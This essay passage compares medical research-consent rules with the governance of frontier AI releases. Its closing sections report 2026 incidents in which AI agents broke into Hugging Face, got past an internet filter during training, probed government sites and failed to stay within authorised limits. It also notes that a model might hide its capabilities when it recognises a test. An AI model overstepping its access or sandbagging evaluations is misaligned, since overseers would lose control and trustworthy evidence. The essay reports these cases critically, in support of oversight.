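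The Gulf War waiver resembles the AI race more than a cardiac arrest does. The people at risk were able to give or refuse consent, there was a hostile rival, and the authorities feared that letting individuals refuse would endanger everyone else. A defender of rapid AI development could reasonably cite the waiver to show that American law sometimes allows urgency to justify waiving consent even for people who are conscious.

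But the Defense Department had a stronger case than an AI developer has. The threat from Iraq's chemical weapons existed whatever the department did with its pills. Doctors had prescribed pyridostigmine for decades, at higher doses, for a disease that weakens the muscles, and animal experiments suggested that it would help against soman. The soldiers who took the pills were the ones who might be gassed. Unlike ChatGPT's users and people who have never used it, they had also joined an organisation in which superiors can order people into mortal danger.

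Even with these advantages, the department failed to tell many soldiers what they were taking, and the nerve gas attack it feared never came. The fear may still have been reasonable in December 1990, but the episode suggests that people who waive consent in a hurry may neglect the safeguards they promised in exchange, and that someone else should decide whether there is an emergency. In 1990 the Defense Department had to persuade the FDA, and since 1999 it has had to persuade the President. An AI company that cites the race makes that decision alone. The President couldn't use the military waiver to help the company, because the law covers members of the armed forces, not civilians.

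## Can people opt out, or be asked afterwards?

Researchers who cannot get consent before a study may still be able to let people refuse in advance, or ask them later. Three arrangements do this, and they differ in what a refusal can still prevent:

- Under an opt-out, researchers tell people about a study and include everyone who does not object. A refusal keeps a person out of it entirely.
- Researchers who seek consent to continue have already begun the treatment. A refusal stops further doses, tests and questionnaires, but it cannot undo what they have done.
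- Researchers who seek consent only to use data want nothing more from the patient's body or time. A refusal can only keep her records out of the results.

Deferred consent usually covers both continuing in the trial and the use of data, but some trials let people decide on each separately. In *Mechanical versus manual chest compressions in the treatment of in-hospital cardiac arrest*, survivors could agree to fill in questionnaires and let researchers use their health records, allow only the use of their records, or decline both.

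### When silence counts as consent

Under Article 30 of the European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation, *Informed consent in cluster trials*, people in some cluster trials of medicines count as having consented if they are told about the trial and do not object. Researchers must tell them beforehand and make clear that they can refuse or leave without disadvantage. The investigator must record every refusal and collect no trial data from people who refuse.

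The conditions are narrow. The trial must take place in a single member state whose law permits the arrangement. It must compare authorised medicines, used as authorised, and patients must receive no treatment beyond standard care. If a group of clinics compared two common blood pressure pills, with each clinic prescribing one of them, a patient who received a clear letter about the trial and did not respond could be included.

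In the United Kingdom she would have to say yes. Since 28 April 2026, *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* have let researchers simplify consent when they test authorised drugs that patients receive in their routine care, with no extra medicines, procedures or tests. Under guidance from the Health Research Authority (HRA), researchers may shorten the information and record the answer in new ways, but they may not presume consent, and the guidance specifically excludes opt-out recruitment. In one of its examples, surgical patients watch a short video about two painkillers, ask questions and sign on a tablet.

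The new rules are for drug trials, so they do not cover studies like the Leeds lung-check trial, which tested an invitation. For drugs, the British approach takes researchers some time and probably loses them some participants, but they know that each participant has at least noticed the question. With an opt-out letter, they cannot tell whether someone who did not reply was happy to join or never opened it.

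### Asking after an emergency

Article 35 of the EU regulation, *Clinical trials in emergency situations*, allows researchers to enrol a patient first and seek consent afterwards. The patient must be suddenly and seriously ill and unable to consent, and there must be no time to ask her representative. Researchers need scientific grounds to expect that the trial could directly benefit her, and the trial must be one they can do only in emergencies. Its risk and burden must be minimal compared with standard treatment. The investigator must certify that he knows of no past objection from her.

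The researcher must then ask, without undue delay, for consent to continue. If a relative consents on the patient's behalf, the researcher must also ask the patient once she can answer. If either refuses, the researcher must tell them that they can object to the use of the data. The American emergency rule does not let them withdraw data already collected.

British law has similar provisions. According to the HRA's *Research in emergency settings*, the treatment and the trial must both be urgent, it must not be reasonably practicable to get a representative's consent beforehand, and an ethics committee must have approved the procedure. Researchers must then seek a representative's consent as soon as possible. The HRA advises them to plan for patients who recover the ability to decide, and in most cases to ask those patients themselves for consent.

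Britain adopted this exception for adults in 2006 and for children in 2008, although the EU directive then in force required prior consent. Pattinson, in *Emergency research and the interests of participants*, thinks the exception was good policy but that nobody could reconcile it with the directive without distorting the text. The European Commission had counted 532 applications for emergency trials since 2004, and ten member states had laws allowing such research without prior consent. Article 35 later added the exception to EU law.

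### PARAMEDIC2

Paramedics had given adrenaline for cardiac arrest for decades when some large observational studies linked it to worse brain function in survivors. The PARAMEDIC2 trial tested adrenaline against a placebo. Five ambulance services covering 24 million people in England and Wales took part, according to the trial's full report (Perkins 2021). If chest compressions and electric shocks had not restarted the patient's heart, a paramedic opened a trial pack containing syringes of either adrenaline or salt water, without knowing which. The trial enrolled 8,014 patients between December 2014 and October 2017.

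People could refuse in advance by wearing a bracelet. The University of Warwick (2014), which ran the trial, had planned to use one because researchers in North America had already done so. A notice from the South Central Ambulance Service (2015) told people how to request the bracelet by telephone, email or an online form, and said the trial team would tell them when to stop wearing it. The organisers trained paramedics not to enrol anyone wearing one.

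The bracelet was a real way to opt out, because someone wearing it would still get ordinary treatment, including adrenaline. The notice was probably the weak part, as in the American plasma trial. Even people who had heard of PARAMEDIC2 may not have thought it worth wearing a bracelet for up to three years to avoid a roughly 1-in-3,000 chance of being enrolled.

After the emergency, research staff sought written consent from the patient or a representative to continue in the trial, but about 97% of the patients died within 30 days. According to slides published by BACCN, an association of critical care nurses, the trial team made information available to relatives and had a process for answering their enquiries. Pocock, Dove and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic analysis of approaches used in cardiac arrest trials to inform relatives*, call this kind of approach passive, as opposed to contacting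 each family. Relatives who never enquired may still not know that the patient was in a trial.

There is a humane reason for not writing to her, since she would learn from the letter, while grieving, that her husband might have received salt water. But not writing also means that nobody has to answer to her. Pocock, Deakin and colleagues (2025), in *Informing relatives of non-surviving patients about research participation following out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, tried sending condolence letters in a later trial. They sent 18 of 33; for the rest, they lacked contact details or the timing was wrong. Nobody complained or enquired, which is mildly encouraging, though 18 letters are very few and silence is as hard to interpret here as in an opt-out.

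Thirty days after the cardiac arrest, 130 of 4,012 patients given adrenaline were alive (3.2%), compared with 94 of 3,995 given the placebo (2.4%). The NHS's *Adrenaline to improve survival in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* gives an adjusted odds ratio of 1.47 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.97), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But adrenaline did not clearly increase the number of people who made a good recovery. *PARAMEDIC-2* (ter Avest and Lameijer, 2019) notes that adrenaline left more survivors with severe brain damage. The trial's main paper, published in 2018, reported severe impairment in 31% of survivors given adrenaline and 18% of those given the placebo.

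These results make it hard to say what the patients would have chosen. In a community survey, 95% of respondents thought long-term survival with good brain function mattered more than just being alive. A patient who shared that view might have preferred the placebo, and one who wanted to survive even with poor brain function would have preferred adrenaline. If the placebo group had survived at the same rate as the adrenaline group, about 35 more of its patients would have been alive after a month. Researchers could not ask those people afterwards what they thought of the trial.

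### FEAST

FEAST tested whether African hospitals should treat children in shock from a severe infection by quickly running a large amount of fluid into a vein. In shock, too little blood reaches the organs. Hospitals in rich countries commonly used this treatment, and many doctors expected it to save children's lives. According to *'The Words Will Pass with the Blowing Wind'*, a study of what staff and parents thought of the consent process, six hospitals in Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania enrolled 3,170 critically ill children aged between two months and twelve years. Staff randomly assigned them to rapid saline, rapid albumin solution (fluid containing a blood protein) or no rapid fluid.

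Parents gave written consent beforehand where possible. If a child needed resuscitation at once, staff could ask for brief spoken assent and leave the full discussion until later. They could also defer consent if the parents were absent or too distressed to take in the information. A mother in a different African study, quoted in *Informed consent in paediatric critical care research*, said she "could not have listened" if staff had come on the day she brought in her child. That paper describes early assent as a quick chance to opt out, but says there is too little evidence to tell whether parents do better with a short explanation first or none until the child is stable.

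The trial stopped early, on the advice of its monitoring committee, because the fluids were doing harm. Kathryn Maitland and her colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2011 that 10.6% of the children given albumin and 10.5% of those given saline died within 48 hours, compared with 7.3% of those who got no rapid fluid. That is about three extra deaths for every hundred children treated. (These figures leave out 29 children with very low blood pressure, all of whom received rapid fluid.)

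Only a trial revealed the harm, as with steroids for head injuries. Pattinson observes that if a patient's interests must always come before those of science, the doctor should give whichever treatment she believes is better. A doctor who followed the practice of rich countries would have given the fluid, and more of her patients would have died.

FEAST also shows that parents who are asked later can still know little about a treatment's effects. Parents gave full consent once their child had stabilised, months or years before anyone knew the trial's result. A father who agreed that his son could stay in the trial might reasonably have believed that the fluid had helped.

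### How many refuse, and who never gets asked

Few people seem to refuse consent when researchers comparing familiar treatments ask for it afterwards. HEAT-PPCI, a trial published in 2014, compared two anti-clotting drugs at a Liverpool hospital in patients who were having heart attacks and needed an urgent procedure to open an artery. Many were awake, but staff waited until later to seek consent. The researchers randomised 1,829 patients and analysed 1,812, so at most 17, fewer than 1%, could have been excluded because they refused.

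That is much lower than the 15.7% who rejected enrolment for themselves in the American community surveys. People may object less to a trial once they have come through it safely, and patients may hesitate to refuse a hospital that has just saved their lives. The Liverpool figure therefore doesn't show that fewer than 1% would have refused beforehand.

The people researchers cannot ask are a bigger problem for the results. Jack Tu and his colleagues reported this in 2004 from a Canadian stroke registry. Nurses sought consent after patients reached hospital, but many died or went home before anyone could approach them. In-hospital mortality was 6.9% among the patients who joined and 21.7% among those who did not. Using only the records of patients who joined would have made stroke look far less deadly than it was.

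In a trial, this bias can hide a treatment's harm. Suppose a trial like FEAST gives rapid fluid to 1,000 children, of whom 105 die, and withholds it from another 1,000, of whom 73 die. Suppose also that 60 of the deaths in the fluid group and 28 in the other group happen before the parents can give full consent, and that the researchers must discard those records. The treatment then looks almost harmless, because the remaining records show 45 deaths among 940 children (4.8%) in the fluid group and 45 among 972 (4.6%) in the other.

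Ethics committees have therefore allowed researchers to keep the data of people who die. *Transfusion and Treatment of severe anaemia in African children (TRACT)*, the protocol of a later trial that reused FEAST's two-stage consent, says that if a child dies after spoken assent but before full consent, staff will include the child's data without seeking full consent. In PARAMEDIC2, researchers had separate approval to process identifiable information without consent, and they knew whether all but seven of the 8,014 patients were alive at 30 days.

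This seems right, since otherwise researchers could miss the deaths that matter most. But it means that only parents whose children survived have a say over the data. *A qualitative feasibility study to inform a randomised controlled trial* reports that parents have generally supported deferred consent in recent research, but that more work is needed on cases in which a child dies.

### Can agreement afterwards authorise anything?

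The main philosophical objection to deferred consent is that it comes too late to be consent. If consent suspends a right, as Tom Dougherty argues, it has to come before the act. If a neighbour borrows your car on Monday without asking, and you tell him on Tuesday that you don't mind, you have forgiven him or waived your complaint, but he still didn't have permission on Monday. Likewise, a patient who wakes up and approves of a trial cannot have authorised the injection she received while unconscious.

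In 1993, the US federal office that then oversaw human research told institutions that they had to obtain consent before enrolling participants and that "deferred consent" did not count. This helps to explain why emergency research stopped that year.

Approval afterwards may also depend on luck, as the Pittsburgh interviews about the plasma trial suggested. How a patient feels later can hardly determine whether a researcher was entitled to inject them.

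Defenders of deferred consent can accept all this and say that urgency and the ethics committee's approval justify the first injection, while the later request for consent covers what happens next. The patient decides whether staff may take more blood, telephone her in six months or, in some trials, use her records. Staff also tell her what they did to her, which treats her as someone entitled to an explanation. Researchers who know they will have to face their patients have an extra reason to design a trial they can defend.

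This reply seems correct, but accepting it means giving up the claim that asking later can justify the treatment. If a trial was too dangerous to begin, consent given afterwards cannot make it acceptable to have begun it. The phrase "deferred consent" obscures this because it suggests that the researcher has only postponed getting permission. British researchers often use the clearer phrase "research without prior consent".

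### Refusing a chatbot, a use of data and a global risk

An opt-out is fair only if people actually see the notice, can refuse easily, and then avoid what they refused. AI companies can meet all three conditions for some purposes.

People can easily opt out of a chatbot when using it is their own choice, because nobody has to open an account and anyone who dislikes a new version can leave. Opting out is harder when an employer requires the tool or a bank makes customers go through it to reach staff. The bank's customers can opt out in practice only if they can reach a person without waiting much longer or paying more. European data protection law partly supports this by giving people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means.

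Opting out is harder when data is used for training. In August 2025 Anthropic told users of its consumer chatbot that it wanted to train models on their conversations. Users had to respond by a deadline to keep using the service, and the notice included a switch that allowed training by default. They could turn it off then or later, but turning it off later would not remove their conversations from models the company had already trained.

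This arrangement gave people notice and a fairly easy way to refuse. Because the switch was preset, someone who clicked through without reading would have allowed the training. That makes it closer to the EU's rule for cluster trials than to the British one, though these standards are for drug trials and don't apply here. Opting out affected only future models.

People who are not customers are even harder to notify. In May 2025 Meta began training AI on the public posts of adults in the European Union, after sending users a notice with a link to an objection form. Someone without an account who appeared in a friend's public photo would not have received that notice.

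None of these refusals would protect a person from a global catastrophe. A developer cannot exempt one objector from a global risk the way a paramedic can leave a patient wearing an opt-out bracelet out of a trial. The developer could keep a register of people who object, which would at least show how many there are. But it should not describe people missing from the register as having agreed, because refusing would have changed nothing for them, so they had little reason to sign up.

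### Asking after a catastrophe

Some defenders of rapid AI development expect people to be grateful later, and they may be right. People who objected to earlier technologies often came to depend on them, and if AI cures cancer, most people alive then will probably be glad someone built it.

But if a catastrophe would kill everyone, people can be asked afterwards only if it didn't happen. Suppose a pollster asks the world in 2040 whether the developers were right to go ahead, and 95% say yes. They might well say so whether the chance of extinction had been 1% or 50%, since either way they are alive and enjoying the benefits. The poll would measure how well things turned out, not whether the risk was reasonable.

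Researchers could not ask most of the patients in PARAMEDIC2 either, but they could still count the deaths and compare the groups, which nobody could do after an extinction. FEAST's data included the children who died, which is how we know that the fluids killed some of them.

If a disaster killed a third of the world's people, the survivors could be asked for their views afterwards, and many would be furious. Their answers could lead to punishment or better laws, but survivors could not answer on behalf of the people who died.

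Asking people to consent to a deployment's continuing also requires that it can still be stopped. If a company has already published a model's weights, a refusal comes too late to stop others from using the model. A developer that intends to ask later therefore has to keep the ability to switch the system off and be willing to do so if people refuse.

### Reversible harms to users

Letting people opt out and asking them afterwards could both work quite well for tests in which the likely harms fall on users and the company can remedy them. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot that asks more questions gives better help with homework. It could tell users a week beforehand, let them refuse with one click and keep the old version available to those who do. Asking users to opt in would be better still, since it is easy to do, but an opt-out seems tolerable when the worst likely result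 is an evening's frustration.

Asking later makes sense mainly when explaining the test beforehand would change the behaviour the company wants to study. Once the company had explained the test, users could have the same choices as the survivors in the chest-compression trial: stay in the study, leave but let the company use the data it had already collected, or leave and have their data deleted. The company would have to ask before it trained a new model on the conversations, because it may be unable to remove them afterwards. Offering these choices would not excuse a test that a review board would have refused to approve.

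Whether a test is reversible also depends on what users do because of it. A company can withdraw a flattering chatbot within days, as OpenAI did in 2025, but it cannot undo what a user did on the chatbot's advice, such as leaving a marriage or stopping medication. A developer should not rely on an opt-out for tests that could plausibly lead to such decisions, or should at least exclude people it has reason to think are vulnerable.

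The developer would face the same problem as the Canadian registry. If it questions only active users, it will miss those who closed their accounts because the test upset them, and anyone who came to serious harm, so it might overstate how many people were happy with the test. It could reduce this bias by counting how many people leave each version and by writing to former users too. An independent committee could decide whether the developer may use the records of people who have died or can't be reached, as ethics committees do in emergency trials.

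## Should a technology be judged by the rules for research?

Carmakers do not submit each new model to a research review board, and nobody seeks the consent of every pedestrian it might hit. Many people think governments should likewise handle AI through laws, courts and elections, rather than through rules designed for clinics and laboratories. Critics answer that people need protection from a grave risk whether or not the activity that creates it is called research.

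### Cars, power stations and software

Most technologies spread without individual consent, but they are still subject to rules. Drivers need licences and insurance, cars must pass safety tests, and a person whose brakes fail can sue the manufacturer. Voters can remove a government that allows a power station they oppose. Software has mostly had lighter rules than cars or power stations, partly because a developer can usually fix a faulty program with an update.

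An individual veto would work badly for things like these. Parliaments let railway companies buy land from unwilling owners because one objector could otherwise have blocked a whole line. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) accepts this point, although he thinks the leading AI companies are acting immorally. He writes that technological progress would stop if everyone could veto a project that affects many people, but that without a veto people could not opt out, so it would be wrong to speak of informed consent. He concludes that informed consent does not suit large engineering projects.

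Research rules were also written in response to the abuse of people in the Nazi camps and at Tuskegee. Paying chatbot customers differ from those people because they are neither captive nor sick, and they can cancel. People who are affected by a chatbot but never signed up for it cannot opt out this way.

Power stations are an awkward example for people who want to release AI first and regulate it later, because a company needs a licence before it opens a nuclear plant and cannot just leave the courts to deal with any damage afterwards. So rejecting research ethics as the standard for AI does not by itself settle whether a developer should need permission to release it.

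### What review costs

Ethics review takes time that some patients do not have. Undark (2024) described Jake Seliger, who had terminal cancer, hoped to join one of two trials, and was frustrated that bureaucratic hurdles can delay them. The magazine City Journal cites estimates that the cumbersome American consent process in a single trial, ISIS-2, led to between 3,600 and 10,000 deaths. ISIS-2 tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug in heart attack patients. Both worked, so any delay in finishing the trial meant more deaths. The blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewing a book by the physician Simon Whitney, claims that the stricter American system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands.

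Whitney and a colleague, Carl Schneider, proposed a way to estimate such losses. The basic idea is to multiply the lives a treatment would save each year by the length of the delay. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, an Australian medical journal article examining the argument, reports that applications in New South Wales spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012. If a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year, a 77-day delay would lead to about 211 preventable deaths. But the committees had the applications for only 45 of those days, and researchers had them for the other 32, presumably to make changes. The estimate also holds only if the treatment works and researchers could not have used the wait to prepare in other ways.

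Even if Whitney is right about medicine, his argument may not apply to frontier AI. Boards prevent few deaths partly because few studies could kill many people. Suppose a new AI system would save a million lives a year, and an independent review would delay it by three months. The delay would result in 250,000 deaths that the system would have prevented. Extinction would kill eight billion people, 32,000 times as many. Counting only expected deaths, the review is therefore worth having if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 32,000. A review that cannot recognise the danger would not lower that chance, and the same number of people would die because of the delay. Someone who puts the whole risk of extinction at one in a billion will also reasonably object to the delay.

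Seliger wanted to risk his own life. Critics of slow review boards have a strong argument in cases like his, but it does not extend to imposing a risk on other people.

### Research exceptionalism

Research exceptionalism is the view that research deserves stricter rules than equally risky activities. Wilson and Hunter defend this view in *Research Exceptionalism* (2010), though they think the usual arguments for it fail. They discuss Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks. They note that television programmes have re-enacted the experiments without asking an ethics committee, and they doubt that any committee would approve them today.

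They offer three other reasons for treating research as special:

- It typically imposes risks on people who do not benefit from them.
- It depends on public trust.
- Its moral questions are complex enough that a committee is the best way to regulate it.

Hunter illustrated the last of these on a BMJ blog with a student who had himself stung on different parts of his body. The student planned to include his eye until his supervisor pointed out that he might go blind. He had been willing to take the risk but had misjudged it. The example supports asking an outsider to assess the risk, though here a supervisor was enough.

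None of the three reasons seems to apply only to research. A release that carried a catastrophic risk would impose it on many people who get little from the product, and developers, like the student, can misjudge a danger they have accepted. The reason about trust fits less well, because researchers need volunteers, while people may use a chatbot from a company they distrust. Wilson and Hunter say that driving needs fairly stringent regulation but not ethics committees. That is presumably because a legislature can set a speed limit that suits millions of similar journeys. A new frontier system raises questions that nobody has answered, so in this respect it is more like a new drug than like driving.

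Some replies to the article objected that not all research is exceptional. A questionnaire about breakfast does not raise the problems that a drug trial does. Wilson and Hunter had partly anticipated this objection. They suggested that if harmless and harmful studies are hard to tell apart beforehand, it may be better to send every study to a committee. Developers face the same choice with model updates, most of which are probably harmless.

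Special rules for research can also be defended by appealing to the patient's relationship with her doctor rather than to risk. *Ethical issues in pragmatic randomized controlled trials*, a review of the literature, defends the distinction between research and practice this way, much as Brody and Miller did, though six of the seven articles it found on the distinction rejected it. If this defence is right, medicine outside research can do without review boards because a doctor's duty of loyalty already protects her patients. An AI company has no comparable duty to its customers, let alone to strangers, so it cannot claim the same exemption.

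One philosopher has argued for a difference in the opposite direction. If people are going to do something dangerous, it is usually better that they do it as research, because somebody then evaluates the results. On this view, research should keep its standards and other fields should learn from them.

### Coleman's trigger

In *Rethinking the Regulatory Triggers for Prospective Ethics Review* (2019), the law professor Carl Coleman argues that the label "research" should not determine what needs review. He considers the "generalizable knowledge" standard ambiguous and ethically irrelevant. He would instead require prior ethics review when an activity exposes some people to more than minimal risk for the potential benefit of others. A harmless questionnaire would then not need review, but a dangerous programme would, even if nobody planned to learn anything from it.

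A frontier release seems to meet this test if the people who fear a catastrophe are right. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot would bear the risk so that other people could have a better one. Developers can say that she might also benefit, perhaps from new medicines, but researchers need a board's approval for drug trials even though the patients might benefit too.

American rules were once somewhat closer to Coleman's position. *Who is the research subject in cluster randomized trials in health research?* quotes 1974 federal regulations that covered harm from "research, development, or related activity", including activity that increases the ordinary risks of daily life. But the regulations protected only people who took part as subjects, so they would still have left out bystanders.

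Coleman's test may cover too much. A city that moves lorries from one street to another puts some residents at risk for the benefit of others. Councils already debate such decisions in public, and residents can vote the councillors out, so an ethics committee would add little. The test is more useful where nobody independent has looked at the risk beforehand. However, Coleman proposes it "at least" for activities that federal agencies conduct or support, and a version limited to those activities would leave out an AI company spending its own money.

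People can decide what to oversee without first settling what research is. Friesen, Kearns and colleagues accepted this on the Bioethics Today site, and were open to keeping the Belmont Report's definitions while drawing the boundary of oversight somewhere else.

### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström asks readers to imagine sitting in the back of a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has started to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Writing in August 2025, Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5.

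Häggström admits three differences between Altman and the taxi driver. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, far more is at stake on both sides, and Altman, unlike the driver, did not ask. He thinks all three make Altman's obligation to hold back stronger than the driver's.

The comparison is persuasive in large part because the jump would save only five minutes. A 1% chance of death shortens the life of a passenger with forty years left by about 146 days on average, roughly 42,000 times the time saved. If one of the relatives were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge, some families would tell the driver to jump. People who expect AI to cure most diseases think of its development as more like this second ride, though GPT-5 was an improved product and not a cure.

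The missing probability doesn't clearly count against Altman either, since it might be far above 1% or far below it. Häggström would not object to a risk of one in 10<sup>30</sup>, which is much smaller than the risk of crossing a street. He believes the current risk from AI is well above 10%, but readers who think it negligible will not see their situation as similar to the taxi passenger's. His better argument concerns the burden of proof. If a driver wants to jump a bridge and nobody knows the odds, the driver should have to show that the jump is safe.

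Häggström's strongest point is about permission. Even on the way to the hospital, the driver ought to ask his passengers, and being in the car himself does not entitle him to decide for them. But he has only three people to ask, all sitting behind him. For eight billion people, Häggström gives up on individual consent and asks for democratic consent instead. That would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understood it, and he thinks there has been neither. A national election would still leave out people abroad, but democratic consent is a political standard that defenders of cars and power stations should find familiar.

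Häggström knows of one precedent for risking everyone's lives. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, though they thought it very unlikely. Their report on the question ended by calling further work "highly desirable", and Häggström finds a similar caveat in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The physicists' report is dated 1946, after the test, so its last sentence is uncertain evidence of how worried they were beforehand. The precedent is a poor one for AI companies in any case, because the Manhattan Project was a secret wartime government programme that few people now cite as a model of public consent.

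### When nobody can sue

Society can govern cars partly because their accidents are separate and fairly small. An injured driver can claim compensation, and the cost gives the manufacturer a reason to build better brakes.

Liability becomes an inadequate deterrent well before the harm reaches extinction. If an AI system killed 1% of the world's population and a court awarded a million dollars for each death, the developer would owe about $80 trillion, far more than any company is worth. Because a developer can lose at most everything it owns, it has too little reason to avoid losses beyond that. If the system killed everyone, there would be no claimants and no court. Protection against such a risk has to work beforehand, whether or not it comes from research ethics.

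### Independent review and safety cases

A developer could adopt some of the safeguards of research without calling its release research or asking for a waiver. The closest thing to independent prior review in 2026 was a promise by the two leading American companies to have embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside each company. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September and that Altman pledged OpenAI would match it.

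Embedded evaluators might learn more than a review board, which mostly reads what investigators send it. But a board can refuse a study, while evaluators working at a company's invitation can only object, resign or go public, unless the company has bound itself by contract. Anthropic and OpenAI each made this decision themselves, and no American regulator could have required it.

OpenAI has also proposed safety cases before major training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Writing one before training resembles writing a research protocol before a trial, and it is early enough to affect what the company builds. It would matter a great deal who judged the argument, because OpenAI approving its own safety cases would be like a surgeon approving her own research protocol.

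*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also questions whether safety cases suit frontier AI. Engineers developed them for mature systems whose hazards they could list. A safety case cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of, so it may give a false sense of safety about the rare failures that would do the most harm.

They describe a related problem with the limits companies set themselves. Some companies would stop if they found a dangerous capability, while others would add safeguards and continue. Companies often leave no safety margin for errors in their tests, and they tend to judge each danger separately and say little about how much total risk is acceptable. In aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents, and manufacturers have to meet it.

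### Volunteers first

Researchers usually give a new drug to a few volunteers first, but this protects people only if researchers leave enough time to see what happens. In London in 2006, researchers gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men about ten minutes apart, and all six became critically ill. Investigators recommended that staff give such a drug to one person and wait before giving it to the next.

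OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages on a much shorter timetable. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that a limited set of organisations would get access from 3 September 2026 and that paying ChatGPT customers would follow "over the coming days". OpenAI kept the most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. A few days may reveal a crash or an obvious fault, but probably not a problem that develops over months of use. OpenAI chose the stages and their length, and no American regulator could have made it wait longer.

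Volunteers can consent only to risks to themselves, and a review committee may reject even those. Segal and Wendler note in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* (2024) that regulations around the world set no limit on the risks to consenting adults, yet most review committees consider some risks too high for them. Even if all of a developer's testers volunteered, someone would still need to ask whether the test should happen.

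### Stopping rules and the pauses of 2026

A data monitoring committee often agrees on its stopping rules before a trial begins. For example, it may plan to recommend stopping if one group is doing so much worse than the other that chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand times. Setting the limit in advance prevents researchers who have spent years on a treatment from moving it as bad results come in. The committee can usually only recommend stopping, but the FDA can put a drug trial on hold even if the sponsor objects.

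AI companies paused some of their work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking tests and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

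On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

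These decisions count in the companies' favour. They cost money, and they weaken the claim that no developer can afford to stop. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is roughly what a stopping rule should achieve, since a test found a serious fault and the developer did not release the model.

But the companies decided when to stop and could decide when to restart. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. How strict that condition is depends on who has to be confident. American officials could investigate and apply pressure, but no regulator had a power like the FDA's to put a trial on hold. The European Commission could restrict a model on the European market, but that would not have stopped a training run in the United States.

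### Registration and results

Researchers register a trial publicly before it begins so that others will notice if the results never appear. American law requires registration for most drug trials after the earliest stage. Without a register, a company could run five trials, publish only the two that went well and mislead doctors.

AI companies publish a good deal about their models, and OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack was unusually open, but the companies still mostly choose what to publish and when. Nobody outside them can say how many dangerous tests they ran in 2026, or how many times managers refused to let a team pause. Ziosi and colleagues found that much less is known about how companies decide to use a system internally than about how they decide to release it, although the most advanced systems are often used internally first.

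A public register could help criminals if it described a hacking test in detail. The company could file those details privately with a regulator and publish only the test's purpose, its dates and what result would make the company stop. Outsiders could then see whether the company kept to its own rule for stopping.

### Licences modelled on drug approval

None of these arrangements lets anyone outside the company veto a release. A licensing system would, by making outside approval a legal condition of release, or even of training.

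American drug approval began after a mass poisoning. In 1937, S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to show the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and gave the agency 60 days to object. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 1962 and required trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

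*Certified Safe* (2024) tells this history and proposes a similar system for frontier AI, modelled mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft. It would apply to any model whose training was to use more than a certain amount of computation, and would work in four steps:

- Before training, the company describes the model, its timetable and the abilities it expects, and the regulator verifies its security measures.
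- During training, which the regulator monitors, the two agree on what the company must prove and which experiments would prove it.
- After training, the company runs those experiments and the regulator checks the results.
- If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for its release and for monitoring afterwards.

The proposal begins before training because a finished model can already do harm inside the company or be stolen. *Certified Safe* cites Altman and Amodei's 2023 statements to the US Senate in support of approval rules. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

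The proposal lists several of its own weaknesses. A company might secretly use an unapproved model internally. Small models might be dangerous, and a threshold based on computation would miss them. Compliance might also slow American companies down. Critics of licensing often add that large companies can bear the cost more easily than small ones, so a licence may protect large companies from competition.

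The hardest problem is that nobody knows which experiments would show that a very capable system is safe. Häggström points out that testers cannot try every situation a model will encounter, and that a model able to recognise a test might hide what it can do. Testers also have to use the model before they know whether doing so is safe. A regulator could approve dangerous systems because they passed the available tests, or refuse every system because no test was good enough. Developers will object that refusing every system amounts to a ban. It does, but drug companies are subject to the same rule. A company may not sell a drug unless it can show that the drug is safe enough, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

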